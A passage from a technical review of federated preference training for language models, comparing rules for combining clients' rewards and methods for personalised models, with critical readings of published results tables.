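| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Ranking, OpinionQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
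| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

On the Pew surveys, APPA did best for the worst-served group with every model, which is much better evidence for adaptive weights than the December paper offers. The headline improvement of up to 28% over averaging matches Gemma's worst-group ranking scores, 0.461 with APPA against 0.359 with averaging. But Gemma scored 0.434 before any training, so APPA improved on the untrained model by only 6%, and most of its advantage over averaging comes from avoiding the drop that averaging caused.

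In the OpinionQA rankings, the minimum rule beat APPA with two of the three models. With Gemma and Qwen, the starting model had a slightly better worst-group score than with any of the rules. In the OpinionQA prediction task, APPA had the best average and worst-group scores with the two larger models, but with Qwen the minimum rule had a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780).

On the Pew surveys, APPA also had a higher average score than the averaging rule, with all three models and in both tasks. This is surprising because the averaging rule trains directly on the average, so with enough training, another rule should not beat it by much on that measure. Some of APPA's advantage probably comes from how well PPO happened to optimise each reward, or from chance. The tables do not show how much scores vary between runs, so it is hard to say how much comes from APPA's weighting of the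 rewards.

The fairness index is even harder to trust here. For Pew predictions, it was 0.030 lower under averaging than under the minimum rule in eight of the nine combinations of model and measure, and 0.032 lower in the ninth. Such a constant difference looks more like an artefact of the calculation than an effect of training, especially since the gap between Gemma's average and worst-group scores was almost the same under both rules (0.027 and 0.026).

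The experiments also test the policy against the preference predictor's estimates of each group's opinions, the same estimates that provide the training rewards. If the predictor is wrong about Nigerians' opinions, a policy that repeats the error still gets a high score for that group.

### Resolving conflicts on the client

Clients can settle some conflicts before the server gets involved. In the method of Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2025), in *FIRM*, every client scores responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and computes a separate gradient $g_j$ for each objective. It then looks for non-negative weights $\lambda_j$, adding up to one, that minimise

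$$\Big\|\sum_j \lambda_j g_j\Big\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$$

where $\beta$ here sets the strength of the second term and has nothing to do with DPO. The client updates its adapter with the weighted gradient, and after several such steps the server averages the adapters.

With only the first term, this rule finds the shortest combination of the gradients. If the gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined gradient is $(0.4, 0.8)$, so a small step improves both objectives at the same rate. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero and the model does not change. Using this rule is an ethical choice, because it rules out changes that would make any objective worse and so favours whatever balance the model already has.

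The second term pulls the weights towards equality, which weakens the veto. Nourzad and colleagues added it because, when the two gradients are similar, a little sampling noise can produce very different weights on different clients. In a test with two clients, the weights diverged without this term and both rewards were lower. With eight clients training TinyLlama, FIRM was more helpful than a version in which the server chose the weights, and about equally harmless. FIRM also needs less communication, because each client sends one adapter, whereas the server-based method needs a gradient for every objective.

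FIRM resolves conflicts between objectives, but not between clients. Its theory and most of its experiments assume that all clients have the same rewards. In one test, half of the clients used a different reward model for helpfulness, and performance was similar, but this is a weak test of disagreement because both models reward helpfulness. If one client wanted a cautious assistant and another a permissive one, each could find its own balance between objectives, but the server would then average the two.

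### Sending each input to one client

MoR, the method in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, uses a router to choose one client's reward model for each response instead of merging the clients' rewards. The clients first train the router to recognise whose data an example comes from, so it chooses the client whose usual inputs look most similar. That client's reward model alone determines which response is better.

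Routing each input to a single client's reward makes sense when clients have different expertise. A hospital should probably judge medical answers and a bank financial ones. When clients disagree about the same kind of input, however, there is no good basis for routing it to one of them, and the chosen client's judgment overrides the others'. The ethical choice here is to give each client authority over its own area, which works only if the areas do not overlap much.

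The main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, and three clients. One client had questions about diagrams, another about books, maps and posters, and the third about positions. The last column of the table adds eight categories that no client had.

| Method | Accuracy on clients' categories (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 76.4 | 62.4 |
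| Average of clients' rewards | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Adaptive alpha rule | 53.3 | 48.2 |
| FedAvg on reward models | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| MoR | 80.0 | 70.1 |
| MoR without router updates during training | 68.4 | 62.8 |
| MoR without normalised rewards | 62.1 | 54.2 |

Averaging the rewards left the model worse than it was without training, and the adaptive rule made it much worse still. Both rules include every reward model's score, though one trained on diagrams may be poor at judging answers about positions. The questions have correct answers, so the clients differ in competence rather than taste, and the result is a poor guide to what would happen if they preferred different answers. In another test, where the training questions came from a distribution unlike any client's, the adaptive rule did slightly better than MoR.

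The last row supports the earlier point about comparable scores. MoR's clients standardise their rewards before sending them, and removing this step lowered overall accuracy by 16 points, even though all three reward models had the same architecture.

Updating the router during training was also essential, but the way MoR does it raises a concern. The feedback to the router depends on whether the policy's training objective has just improved, so the router could learn to favour clients whose reward models are easy to satisfy. (As printed, the formula gives the router a 1 when the objective fails to improve, which is presumably a slip.)

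Since only one client scores each response, MoR needs far fewer evaluations than rules that have every client score every response. MoR also became more private in the May 2026 version of *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, which keeps the reward models with the clients. In the first version, from February, clients uploaded their reward models to the server and downloaded everyone else's.

### Voting

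A vote, such as FedBiscuit's majority vote among selectors, uses only which response each voter prefers, so the arbitrary zero and scale of each client's scores don't affect the result. For example, adding 0.7 to all of a client's scores, or multiplying them by ten, doesn't change which response it prefers.

Majority voting rests on the ethical choice to give every voter an equal say, but a vote does not record how strongly people feel. This loss of information is behind the distortion results. Suppose three groups give one response rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and another 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The first response wins by two votes to one, but a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both choose the second, which has a higher average (0.63 against 0.40) and a higher minimum (0.5 against 0).

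Voting has another difficulty when there are more than two responses. Arrow's theorem, which Park and colleagues cite as a reason for using numerical rewards, shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions all at once. Majority preferences can also form a cycle in which every response loses to some other one. Nash learning is one way to handle such cycles. Without a KL limit, its target is a von Neumann winner, a policy that can mix several responses.

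Park and colleagues also propose that each client divide 100% among the possible responses, which is something between a vote and a reward. If one client reports 90% for the first response and 10% for the second, and another reports 30% and 70%, a simple vote is tied. Their method takes the geometric mean of the two reports for each response and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The first response gets 66%, because the first client's preference is stronger. If clients' choices follow the many-response version of the Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to averaging their rewards. It therefore makes the same utilitarian choice, and a client that usually reports 99% will have more influence than one that rarely goes above 60%.

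## Whether one shared model serves no group well

Every rule for combining rewards produces some compromise, and one might object that a compromise between opposite preferences is no use to anybody:

1. Clients disagree about the same pairs of responses.
2. Training a shared model averages their preferences.
3. No single ranking of responses suits clients who disagree.
4. Therefore, the shared model suits no one.

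One shared model can serve most clients well even if no ranking suits everyone, because the clients it fails may be a small minority. If 90% of clients prefer detailed answers, for example, the pooled preference favours detailed answers and most clients get what they want. The claim that a shared model serves no group well is more plausible when opposed groups are equally large, because their pooled preference is then close to 50%.

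The answer also depends on the baseline. Comparing the shared model with a model each client trains alone is more useful than comparing it with a coin toss, which is easy to beat. *Federated Agent Optimization* defines a client's collaboration gain as its result with the federation minus its result without it, and requires this gain to be at least zero for every client, since a rational client would otherwise stay out. A shared model that is useless as delivered could still pass this test if clients can easily adapt it to their own data.

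### How far people disagree

In MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, two experts who judged the same pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). The experts used a five-point scale, so some of these disagreements may be between a preference and a tie. The study also found that two pools of annotators could differ on many pairs and still rank six language models in the same order. People who disagree about single answers may therefore agree about which assistant is better overall. With ten models, however, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with probability 0.86.

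People also agree much more about the importance of some qualities than others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Beforehand, the participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A single model can therefore give nearly everyone the accuracy and fluency they want, regardless of how it handles values.

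The PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their data can't be used to measure how often they would disagree about the same pair of responses, but it can be used to measure how well one person's choices predict another's. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants, predicted the choices of 278 others with 64.0% accuracy. That is clearly better than guessing, even though Kirk and colleagues had asked for many conversations about values and controversial subjects. But 64% is an average over people with about 19 test pairs each, and it could include people whose choices the model consistently gets wrong.

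### When the majority wins

Averages can hide such people completely. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, trained one standard reward model on each of two datasets in which 15% of users had minority preferences:

| Dataset | All users (%) | Majority (%) | Minority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| DSP | 71.7 | 78.8 | 31.5 |

Overall accuracy was 71.7%, but the model did worse than random guessing for the DSP minority. The researchers constructed both user populations, so the size of the gap depends on how they chose the minority. In Personal-LLM, the minority seems to agree with the majority about many pairs, since a model that mostly learned the majority's preferences still predicted the minority's correctly more than half the time.

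A further experiment shows how strongly the groups' preferences conflict. Zhao and colleagues started with a reward model that also receives the user's identity and trained it further on the minority's choices alone. On DSP, this raised the minority's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% and lowered the majority's from 78.4% to 49.4%. On Personal-LLM, the minority gained 16 points and the majority lost 15, but the final model still predicted three quarters of the majority's choices. Even before this extra training, the DSP minority's accuracy of 69.7% was more than twice what it was with the standard model. One model can represent several rankings if it receives the user's identity, so the third premise is about rankings more than models.

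These are accuracies of reward models, and what clients experience is the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues trained policies on rewards from different mixtures of two simulated groups. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, from each group's point of view. The table gives the average win rate over three pairs of groups:

| Training | First group (%) | Second group (%) |
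|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The differences are small for 50 prompts, but the second group's win rate fell in all three pairs when its share of users dropped from half to one eleventh. With equal groups, both slightly preferred the new policy to the old one, so even in that case the shared policy did not fail everyone. Preference training can improve qualities that both groups like.

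MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on the worst-off group's reward, also produced a single policy, and that policy beat the starting model for both groups. However, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF's answers also get worse for a minority as that minority shrinks, presumably because a small group provides too little data to learn its reward well.

Ordinary training can neglect a minority even when one policy would suit everybody. In the film-review experiment, short, positive reviews would have suited everybody, so the third premise was false there. Chakraborty and colleagues report that training on a single reward still produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones.

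### Protecting the worst-off group

DPO has a similar remedy. In place of the average loss, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data of group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it faster when the group's loss is high.

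On its own, this rule would do badly with groups that want opposite answers. If the policy cannot tell two such groups apart, any move towards one raises the other's loss. The higher of the two losses is therefore lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's odds, which gives both groups a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Although the rule is meant to protect the minority, it can thus replace a model that serves the majority with one that serves neither group, however small the minority is.

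Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group's name to the prompt, so that one policy can learn a different ranking for each group. They tested a squared-loss variant of the method on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five random seeds, it gave Gemma-2B a lower loss and a higher accuracy than ordinary training did for the country where the model performed worst.

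The worst-off countries were the second and fifth groups, which were not just those with the least data. They would be Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists them, and Japan had the most questions of any country. Both groups already had the lowest accuracies before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model itself struggles with them, which is a different problem from being outweighed in training by larger groups. They also report that their method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

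### Four equal groups with opposite tastes

Kim and colleagues tested the argument most directly. They simulated 40 clients in four groups of ten, with each group having different tastes in level and tone. They used FedAvg to train a reward model based on Qwen2-0.5B for 200 rounds, and in each round five clients took 30 local steps. For comparison, they also trained one centralized model on everybody's data and four centralized models, one for each true group. Every client then adapted its starting model to its own preference pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients.

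| Groups | Starting model | Accuracy before adaptation (%) | After ten local steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One centralized model | 50.5 | 52.2 |
| Equal | One model per true group | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Equal | FedAvg | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| Unequal | One centralized model | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| Unequal | One model per true group | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| Unequal | FedAvg | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Unequal | FedAvg, sampling groups equally | 55.0 | 92.4 |

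Before adaptation, the shared model for equal-sized groups was no more accurate than chance on average, much as the argument predicts. But accuracies of about 20% and 80% for individual groups show that it still favored some groups over others, even though none was larger. Only five clients took part in each round, so random sampling may have caused the imbalance.

Ten local training steps then took every group above 90%. Clients could not have done this alone, since in a second set of experiments those that started from the untrained reward model reached only 50.0% after ten steps and 58.1% after 80. Although the shared model seemed to suit no one, its collaboration gain was therefore about 40 points for the average client.

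FedAvg's lead over the four group models was smaller. It was 2 points after ten steps, but only 0.3 points (92.5% against 92.2%) when Kim and colleagues doubled the training to 400 rounds. It grew to 3 points after 80 local steps. The safer conclusion is that a shared starting point was about as good as knowing every client's true group, information no real server would have.

### Why a poor judge can be a good starting point

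To predict these clients' choices, a reward model has to distinguish the elementary response from the PhD-level one and then score one of them higher. Averaging the clients' models strengthens the ability to tell the responses apart, which all clients need, but cancels the preference for one over the other, because the clients disagree about it. The second premise of the argument is therefore only half right.

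The margins show how one-sided each model has become. A pair's margin $m$ is the score of the client's preferred response minus the score of the other, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. For wrong predictions, the margin averaged −2.3 with FedAvg and −15.8 with the single centralized model. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope has size 0.91 at −2.3 and almost exactly 1 at −15.8. The loss therefore pushes these margins upward about equally strongly in both models, but the average margin must rise nearly seven times as far in the centralized model to reach zero, above which a prediction is correct.

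Kim and colleagues put more emphasis on flatness, meaning how little the gradient changes from one step to the next. They measure it with the gradient quotient. If $g_j(\theta)$ is the gradient for parameter $j$, $n$ is the number of parameters and $\eta$ is the step size, then

$$\text{GQ} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| \frac{g_j(\theta - \eta\, g(\theta))}{g_j(\theta)} - 1 \right|$$

The quotient was 0.10 for FedAvg, 0.86 for the group models and 1.14 for the single centralized model. A quotient of 0.10 means that a typical component of the gradient changes by a tenth after one step, so the next step continues in much the same direction. When the quotient is around 1, the next step may undo part of the last one.

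Flatness and margins changed together in these experiments, so it is hard to say which matters more. Small margins alone are not enough. Clients that started from an untrained reward model, which presumably also has small margins, learned almost nothing in ten steps.

The benefit also depends on how the clients train. With the default learning rate, accuracy after adaptation rose as Kim and colleagues increased the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the effect largely disappeared. This fits the explanation, since averaging can cancel the clients' choices only after their models have learned opposite ones. A federation that uses a smaller learning rate or fewer local steps might therefore not get the same result.

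### Unequal groups

In the unequal experiment, the two groups of 15 clients wanted elementary explanations and the two groups of five wanted PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds, the shared model's accuracy ranged from 98% for clients who wanted elementary, humorous answers to about 10% for those who wanted PhD-level, serious ones. Ten local steps did not change the average.

The shared model probably did not serve a majority of clients. It was right 98% of the time for the first group, so it must nearly always favour humour, but clients were evenly split on tone, 20 to 20. If half of each client's test pairs were about level and half about tone, the model was right only about 50% of the time for the equally large group that wanted elementary, serious answers. This would produce an average of roughly 61.8%, which matches the result. On that assumption, the model suited 15 of the 40 clients, and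 group size does not explain why it favoured humour.

The failure to adapt is consistent with the size of the margins, which now averaged −27.0 for wrong predictions. One local step moved 97% of the wrong test pairs in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

Kim and colleagues then changed only how the server chose the five clients for each round, taking one from every group and the fifth at random. The average margin of wrong predictions shrank to −3.7, and accuracy reached 92.4% with ten local steps. This sampling also nearly balances humorous and serious clients within each round, so it may help by preventing random swings as well as by correcting for group size.

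More training had almost the same effect. After 400 rounds of ordinary FedAvg with the same unequal groups, the shared model scored 55.6% before adaptation and 90.6% after ten steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training but does not prevent it from producing a good starting point. Surprisingly, though, further training on the same unequal groups made the model less one-sided. Perhaps its one-sidedness varies from round to round, and the 200-round experiment happened to stop when it was high. The results come from a single random seed, so they cannot show whether this explanation is right.

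*Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), an earlier version of the work, also found that starting from a single shared model gave the best personalized models with unequal groups, provided that clients did enough local training. This supports the more optimistic reading, but the same first author ran both studies with a similar design.

### The FedGD algorithm

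A real server does not know its clients' preference groups, so it cannot sample them equally. FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing) first estimates the groups and then trains one shared reward model:

1. The server keeps several temporary models, called experts, and a reference model. It assigns each client to an expert at random.
2. In each round, the server samples the current groups equally. Each selected client trains its group's expert and returns the result. The server uses the results to update the experts, and averages all of them to update the reference model.
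3. Every 20 rounds, the clients regroup by validation loss as in FedBiscuit, but without the equal-size rule. The server then resets every expert to the reference model, so that no expert keeps what it learned from clients who have left.
4. Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups and discards the experts.
5. The server trains a new reward model on clients sampled equally from the groups. It averages the returned models within each group, weighted by the amount of data, and then gives every group equal weight.
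6. Each client adapts the finished model to its own preferences.

With four experts, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. With two, it separated clients by preferred level but not by preferred tone, yet accuracy after ten local steps was still 91.0%, compared with 92.4% for four. The server apparently needs only a rough grouping that corrects the worst imbalance. Starting the final model afresh mattered more. When Kim and colleagues continued from the reference model instead, accuracy with equal groups fell from 94.6% to 88.0%.

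FedGD has a modest advantage over ordinary FedAvg when both get 400 rounds in total. With unequal groups, FedGD led by 1.8 points after ten local steps, and the two were level after 80. Before adaptation, FedBiscuit's separate models did much better than either (78.5%), but they improved to only 80.8% after 80 steps. Clients that cannot adapt a model would therefore be better off with one of FedBiscuit's.

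Even ten steps may require more data than some clients have. If the batches contain 16 preference pairs, as they do during federated training, ten steps use 160. Each simulated client had about 1,200 pairs, whereas the phone users in earlier examples might have a dozen.

### The 34 real annotators

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 34 annotators from the TL;DR data, using three base models. Local training and adaptation both lasted 240 steps.

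| Base model | Local training (%) | FedAvg before adaptation (%) | FedAvg after (%) | FedGD after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 54.6 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen (1.5B) | 61.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemma (2B) | 67.7 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 |

Without any adaptation, the shared model beat the annotators' own local models by between 4 and 7 points on average. With Gemma, it predicted an annotator's choice 71.3% of the time, close to the annotators' 73% rate of agreement. Adapting it to each annotator added only 0.2 points.

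The spread in accuracy between annotators suggests that the average does not hide a neglected minority and that one ranking serves nearly all of them about equally well. Each person had only 50 test pairs, so even if the adapted Gemma model had suited all 34 people equally well, chance would have given their measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The actual standard deviation was 7.0. A single annotator for whom the model was right only 30% of the time would probably have raised it above 9.

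FedGD beat FedAvg with every base model, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. Gains this small could be chance, given one seed and 1,700 test pairs in total.

The centralized baseline looks weak in these tests. A model trained on all the annotators' data scored 3 to 7 points below FedAvg before adaptation, with the largest gap for Gemma. Federated training usually struggles to match centralized training, so the centralized models may have been overfitted or poorly tuned. The same could be true of the separate group models in the synthetic experiments, which were also trained centrally.

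Kim and colleagues tested reward models, and a chat model that serves no group well would fail differently. A reward model with 50% accuracy is useless as a judge, but when two groups' preferences cancel in DPO, the chat model stays near the reference model, which is still a competent assistant. However, a client who has adapted a reward model must still use it to train or steer a chat model to get better answers.

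### Control tasks where averaging did harm

Averaging can leave clients with a poor starting point. *FedPref* (Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, 2025) studies clients that share several objectives but weigh them differently. In one task, submarines search for treasure, and the most valuable treasure lies deepest. A client that gives most weight to a short trip should take what is nearby, while one that gives most weight to treasure should dive. A shared policy might settle on a medium depth that suits neither.

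The researchers tested five such control tasks, with 10 or 20 clients each. The table shows the average reward when clients' preferences were equally spaced, which made them differ the most. Higher rewards are better, but they can't be compared across tasks.

| Task | Training alone | FedAvg | FedAvg, then local training | FedPref (better variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 18.5 | −55.6 | −17.0 | 29.5 |
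| Minecart | −1.7 | −6.8 | −6.2 | −2.2 |
| Deep-Sea Treasure | 0.7 | −17.9 | −36.0 | 2.8 |
| Halfcheetah | 2,266 | 1,952 | 3,023 | 3,168 |
| Continuous Lunar Lander | 22.5 | 28.0 | 6.4 | 45.3 |

For the average client, FedAvg did worse than training alone in four of the five tasks. When two milder distributions of preferences are included, it did worse in 9 of 15 cases, though some of those gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

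FedPref gives each client its own average of the other clients' models, with more weight on models that are changing in similar ways. The server measures similarity by comparing the directions of the largest changes in each layer. When a cluster's average model stops changing, the server infers that the members' models are changing in different directions and splits the cluster in two. The clients never have to reveal their preferences. In a test on Lunar Lander with four sets of five like-minded clients, the server had separated all four sets correctly by round 16. FedPref beat training alone in every task in the table except Minecart.

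A final round of local training after FedAvg lowered the average reward in 10 of the 15 cases, whereas Kim and colleagues saw a quick recovery in their experiments. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the shared policy was too far from each client's best policy to correct in one round. In Halfcheetah, however, local training after FedAvg helped under all three distributions and beat training alone each time.

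The difference probably comes from what the clients have in common. The simulated clients with opposite tastes needed the same features and only had to reverse the judgment, whereas a deep dive and a short trip require different sequences of actions. The control clients also trained small networks, while Kim and colleagues adapted a pretrained language model that could already tell an elementary explanation from an expert one. Federated chat models also start from a pretrained model, so the language experiments are probably the better guide to them. However, a policy that has to write very differently for different clients may run into some of the same difficulty as the submarines.

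## Personalized models for clients who disagree

Clients who want opposite answers can still train together if they share one part of a model and each keep another part private. Which part is private determines how much a device must store and train, and what a new client gets before it has much data of its own.

### What to share and what to keep

Giving each client its own base model would allow the most freedom but require the most memory. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training takes about 84 gigabytes, because the client must also store each parameter's gradient and the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. A new client would also gain nothing from the others, since every client would start from the same public model. Federated methods therefore share the base model, either by freezing it or by averaging the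 clients' changes to it.

A private LoRA adapter for a model of this size can be as small as 8 megabytes, although the client still has to run the base model. The adapter has no effect at first, so a new client gets the shared model's answers until it has trained the adapter on its own preference pairs. Training is faster from a good shared starting point, as it was for the simulated clients of Kim and colleagues, though those clients had far more pairs than a typical phone user.

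A reward head is a small network that turns the base model's internal features into a score. It can have as few as 200,000 parameters, which take up less than half a megabyte. The score affects the answers a client sees only if the client uses it to train the policy or to choose among several generated answers. A new client's reward head starts with random values, so its scores are not useful until the client has trained it.

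The option that needs the fewest resources is a short code, a list of numbers describing the user that the shared model receives along with the prompt. A code of 32 numbers takes up 128 bytes. An encoder can compute it from a new client's preference pairs without any training on the device. But a code can only select among behaviours that the shared model has already learned, so it does little for a client whose preferences are unlike anyone else's.

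### Private adapters in pFedDPO

In pFedDPO, Jiang and Sarkar share the base model and keep the adapters private. The server sends out the base model, and each client adds its own adapter and takes a few DPO steps that change both. Each client then sends back only its change to the base model, and the server averages these changes. Jiang and Sarkar argue that averaging the adapters would mix incompatible preferences, and that an adapter trained on someone's choices could reveal private information.

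The drawback is that clients have to train and upload the whole base model. The experiments used DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, or 164 megabytes at two bytes each. The adapter has only about 147,000 parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each upload would again take a phone nearly four hours. Jiang and Sarkar mention a variant that would send low-rank updates and still keep the adapters private, but have not developed it.

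Their convergence bound has the same form as Jiang's bound for FedDPO, with two changes. It replaces $\kappa^2$, the difference between clients' gradients, with $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$, the difference that remains after each client has adjusted its adapter as well as it can. It also adds a term for adapters that are not yet fully adjusted. They hope that $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is smaller than $\kappa^2$, but this is guaranteed only under further conditions, such as clients' adapters changing the model in similar directions. An adapter also cannot compensate for differences in layers that it does not modify, whatever its rank. The proof reuses Jiang's lemmas, so it has the same unsupported drift term.

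Five clients with 120 preference pairs each trained for 80 rounds. These are the approximate results on SHP, the Reddit dataset:

| Method | Gradient norm | Training loss | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized DPO | 0.70 | 0.10 (unstable) | 0.75 |
| FedDPO | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| pFedDPO | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

None of these results shows a benefit to users. pFedDPO did best only on the gradient norm, which does not indicate whether the answers are good. Accuracy would matter more to users, but it was measured only on pairs that the clients had trained on, and pFedDPO ranked about 12 fewer of the 600 correctly than FedDPO. The centralized model is a weak comparison because it processed 4 pairs per step while the federation processed 20.

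On HH-RLHF, Jiang and Sarkar report an accuracy of about 0.95 for pFedDPO and 0.92 for FedDPO. But they give 0.90 to 0.92 for pFedDPO in two other descriptions of the same set-up, which would remove its advantage.

The experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from personalization. Jiang and Sarkar call the clients' data non-identical, but they list random partitioning among their limitations. If the split was random, the clients had no consistent differences in preference for the adapters to learn. The differences between clients' gradients shrank by 85 to 90% on SHP, but gradients shrink as any model fits its data, and they did not measure this for FedDPO.

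### Private heads in FedPDPO

Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FedPDPO*, do the reverse with the adapter. Clients freeze the base model, share a LoRA adapter and keep three other parts private:

- a language head, the last layer, which turns the model's features into token probabilities;
- a reward head, which turns the same features into a score;
- a bottleneck, a small network that adjusts the features before they reach the two heads.

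In each round, a client trains its private parameters with the adapter fixed, then trains the adapter with the private parameters fixed, and uploads the adapter. With DistilGPT-2, the adapter has about 0.3 million parameters, so the upload is well under a megabyte. The client also trains about 39 million private parameters, nearly all in the language head, which grows with the vocabulary. For a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 4,096 features, the head would have more than 600 million parameters, a lot for a phone to train.

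The loss adds the reward head's opinion to the policy's. If $\rho_i$ is client $i$'s reward head and $h$ is the log-ratio from DPO, the combined gap for a preference pair is

$$\Delta = \big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_0)\big) + w\,s\,\big(\rho_i(x,y_1) - \rho_i(x,y_0)\big)$$

and training minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The factor $s$ gives the two gaps the same average size, and the weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training.

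A confident reward head can weaken the policy's training signal. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's gap is 10 and the reward head adds 15. The combined gap of 25 implies a 92% chance of the recorded choice, compared with 73% for the policy alone. The loss then updates the policy less than a third as strongly as ordinary DPO would. But in a test with ten clients, removing the reward head lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 81.9%. The test measured only the policy's ranking, so the reward head must have helped indirectly, perhaps by improving the features that both heads use.

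The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over clients and five runs. The baselines are four older methods for personalized federated learning, trained with DPO.

| Data | Clients | FedAvg (%) | Best rival (%) | FedPDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| Film reviews | 10 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Secure code | 3 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Secure code | 11 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
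| Three different datasets | 3 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |

With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, FedPDPO scored 76.6% on the last task, compared with 74.2% for the next best method. The gains are consistent and much larger than the variation between runs. In the tests with three clients, every client improved. On the film reviews, for example, the client with the hardest pairs scored 74.8% with FedPDPO and 69.5% with FedAvg.

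Private heads probably explain much of FedPDPO's lead over FedAvg. With ten clients, two other methods that keep a head private scored about 80%, nearly halfway from FedAvg to FedPDPO. Some of the remaining lead may come from extra training, since FedPDPO's clients made an additional pass over their data in every round to train the private parts. The figures may also be slightly high, because they may come from each run's best round. Zhu and colleagues reported the best test accuracy from any round when they compared different settings, and the numbers for their chosen settings match the main results exactly.

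These clients had different data, but nothing suggests that they had conflicting preferences. In the film reviews, all clients preferred the positive continuation and differed only in how hard their pairs were to tell apart. In the code data, all clients preferred secure code, but in different programming languages. FedPDPO is therefore promising for task heterogeneity, but its value for clients who disagree is unknown.

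### An inferred code in FedVPA-GP

Koo and colleagues presented FedVPA-GP at ICML 2026. The method represents each client's taste by a hidden variable $z$, a vector of 32 numbers. For each preference pair, an encoder takes the difference between the model's features for the chosen and rejected responses and outputs a normal distribution for $z$, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. A binary selector, similar to the one in FedBis, then predicts the client's choice from the two responses and a sample of $z$.

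The clients train the encoder and selector together. As in FedBis, the server then trains one policy with DPO on the selector's labels, but each label is for a particular client's code. The policy also receives the code as additional input, so it can give different answers to different clients.

Training can make such codes useless. The loss penalises wrong predictions, but it also penalises the KL divergence between a client's distribution and a prior, meaning the distribution expected before seeing the client's data. FedVPL, the simplest version, uses a standard normal prior, for which the divergence is

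$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{32}\big(\mu_{ij}^2 + \sigma_{ij}^2 - \log \sigma_{ij}^2 - 1\big)$$

The divergence is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. For a client with few pairs, an informative code may improve predictions too little to offset the resulting penalty. If the encoder then outputs the standard normal for every client, a failure called posterior collapse, the codes are pure noise and the selector learns to ignore them.

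FedVPA-GP's first remedy is a mixture prior, made from the codes of the clients $\mathcal{S}$ that took part in the previous round:

$$p_i(z) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} w_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

Each client learns its own weights $w_j$, so it can favour other clients with similar codes. Suppose the codes have one dimension and a variance of 1, and two equal groups are centred at 2 and −2. A code centred at 2 has a divergence of 2 from the standard normal prior. Its divergence from an even mixture of the two groups is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and this approaches zero if the client puts all the weight on its own group.

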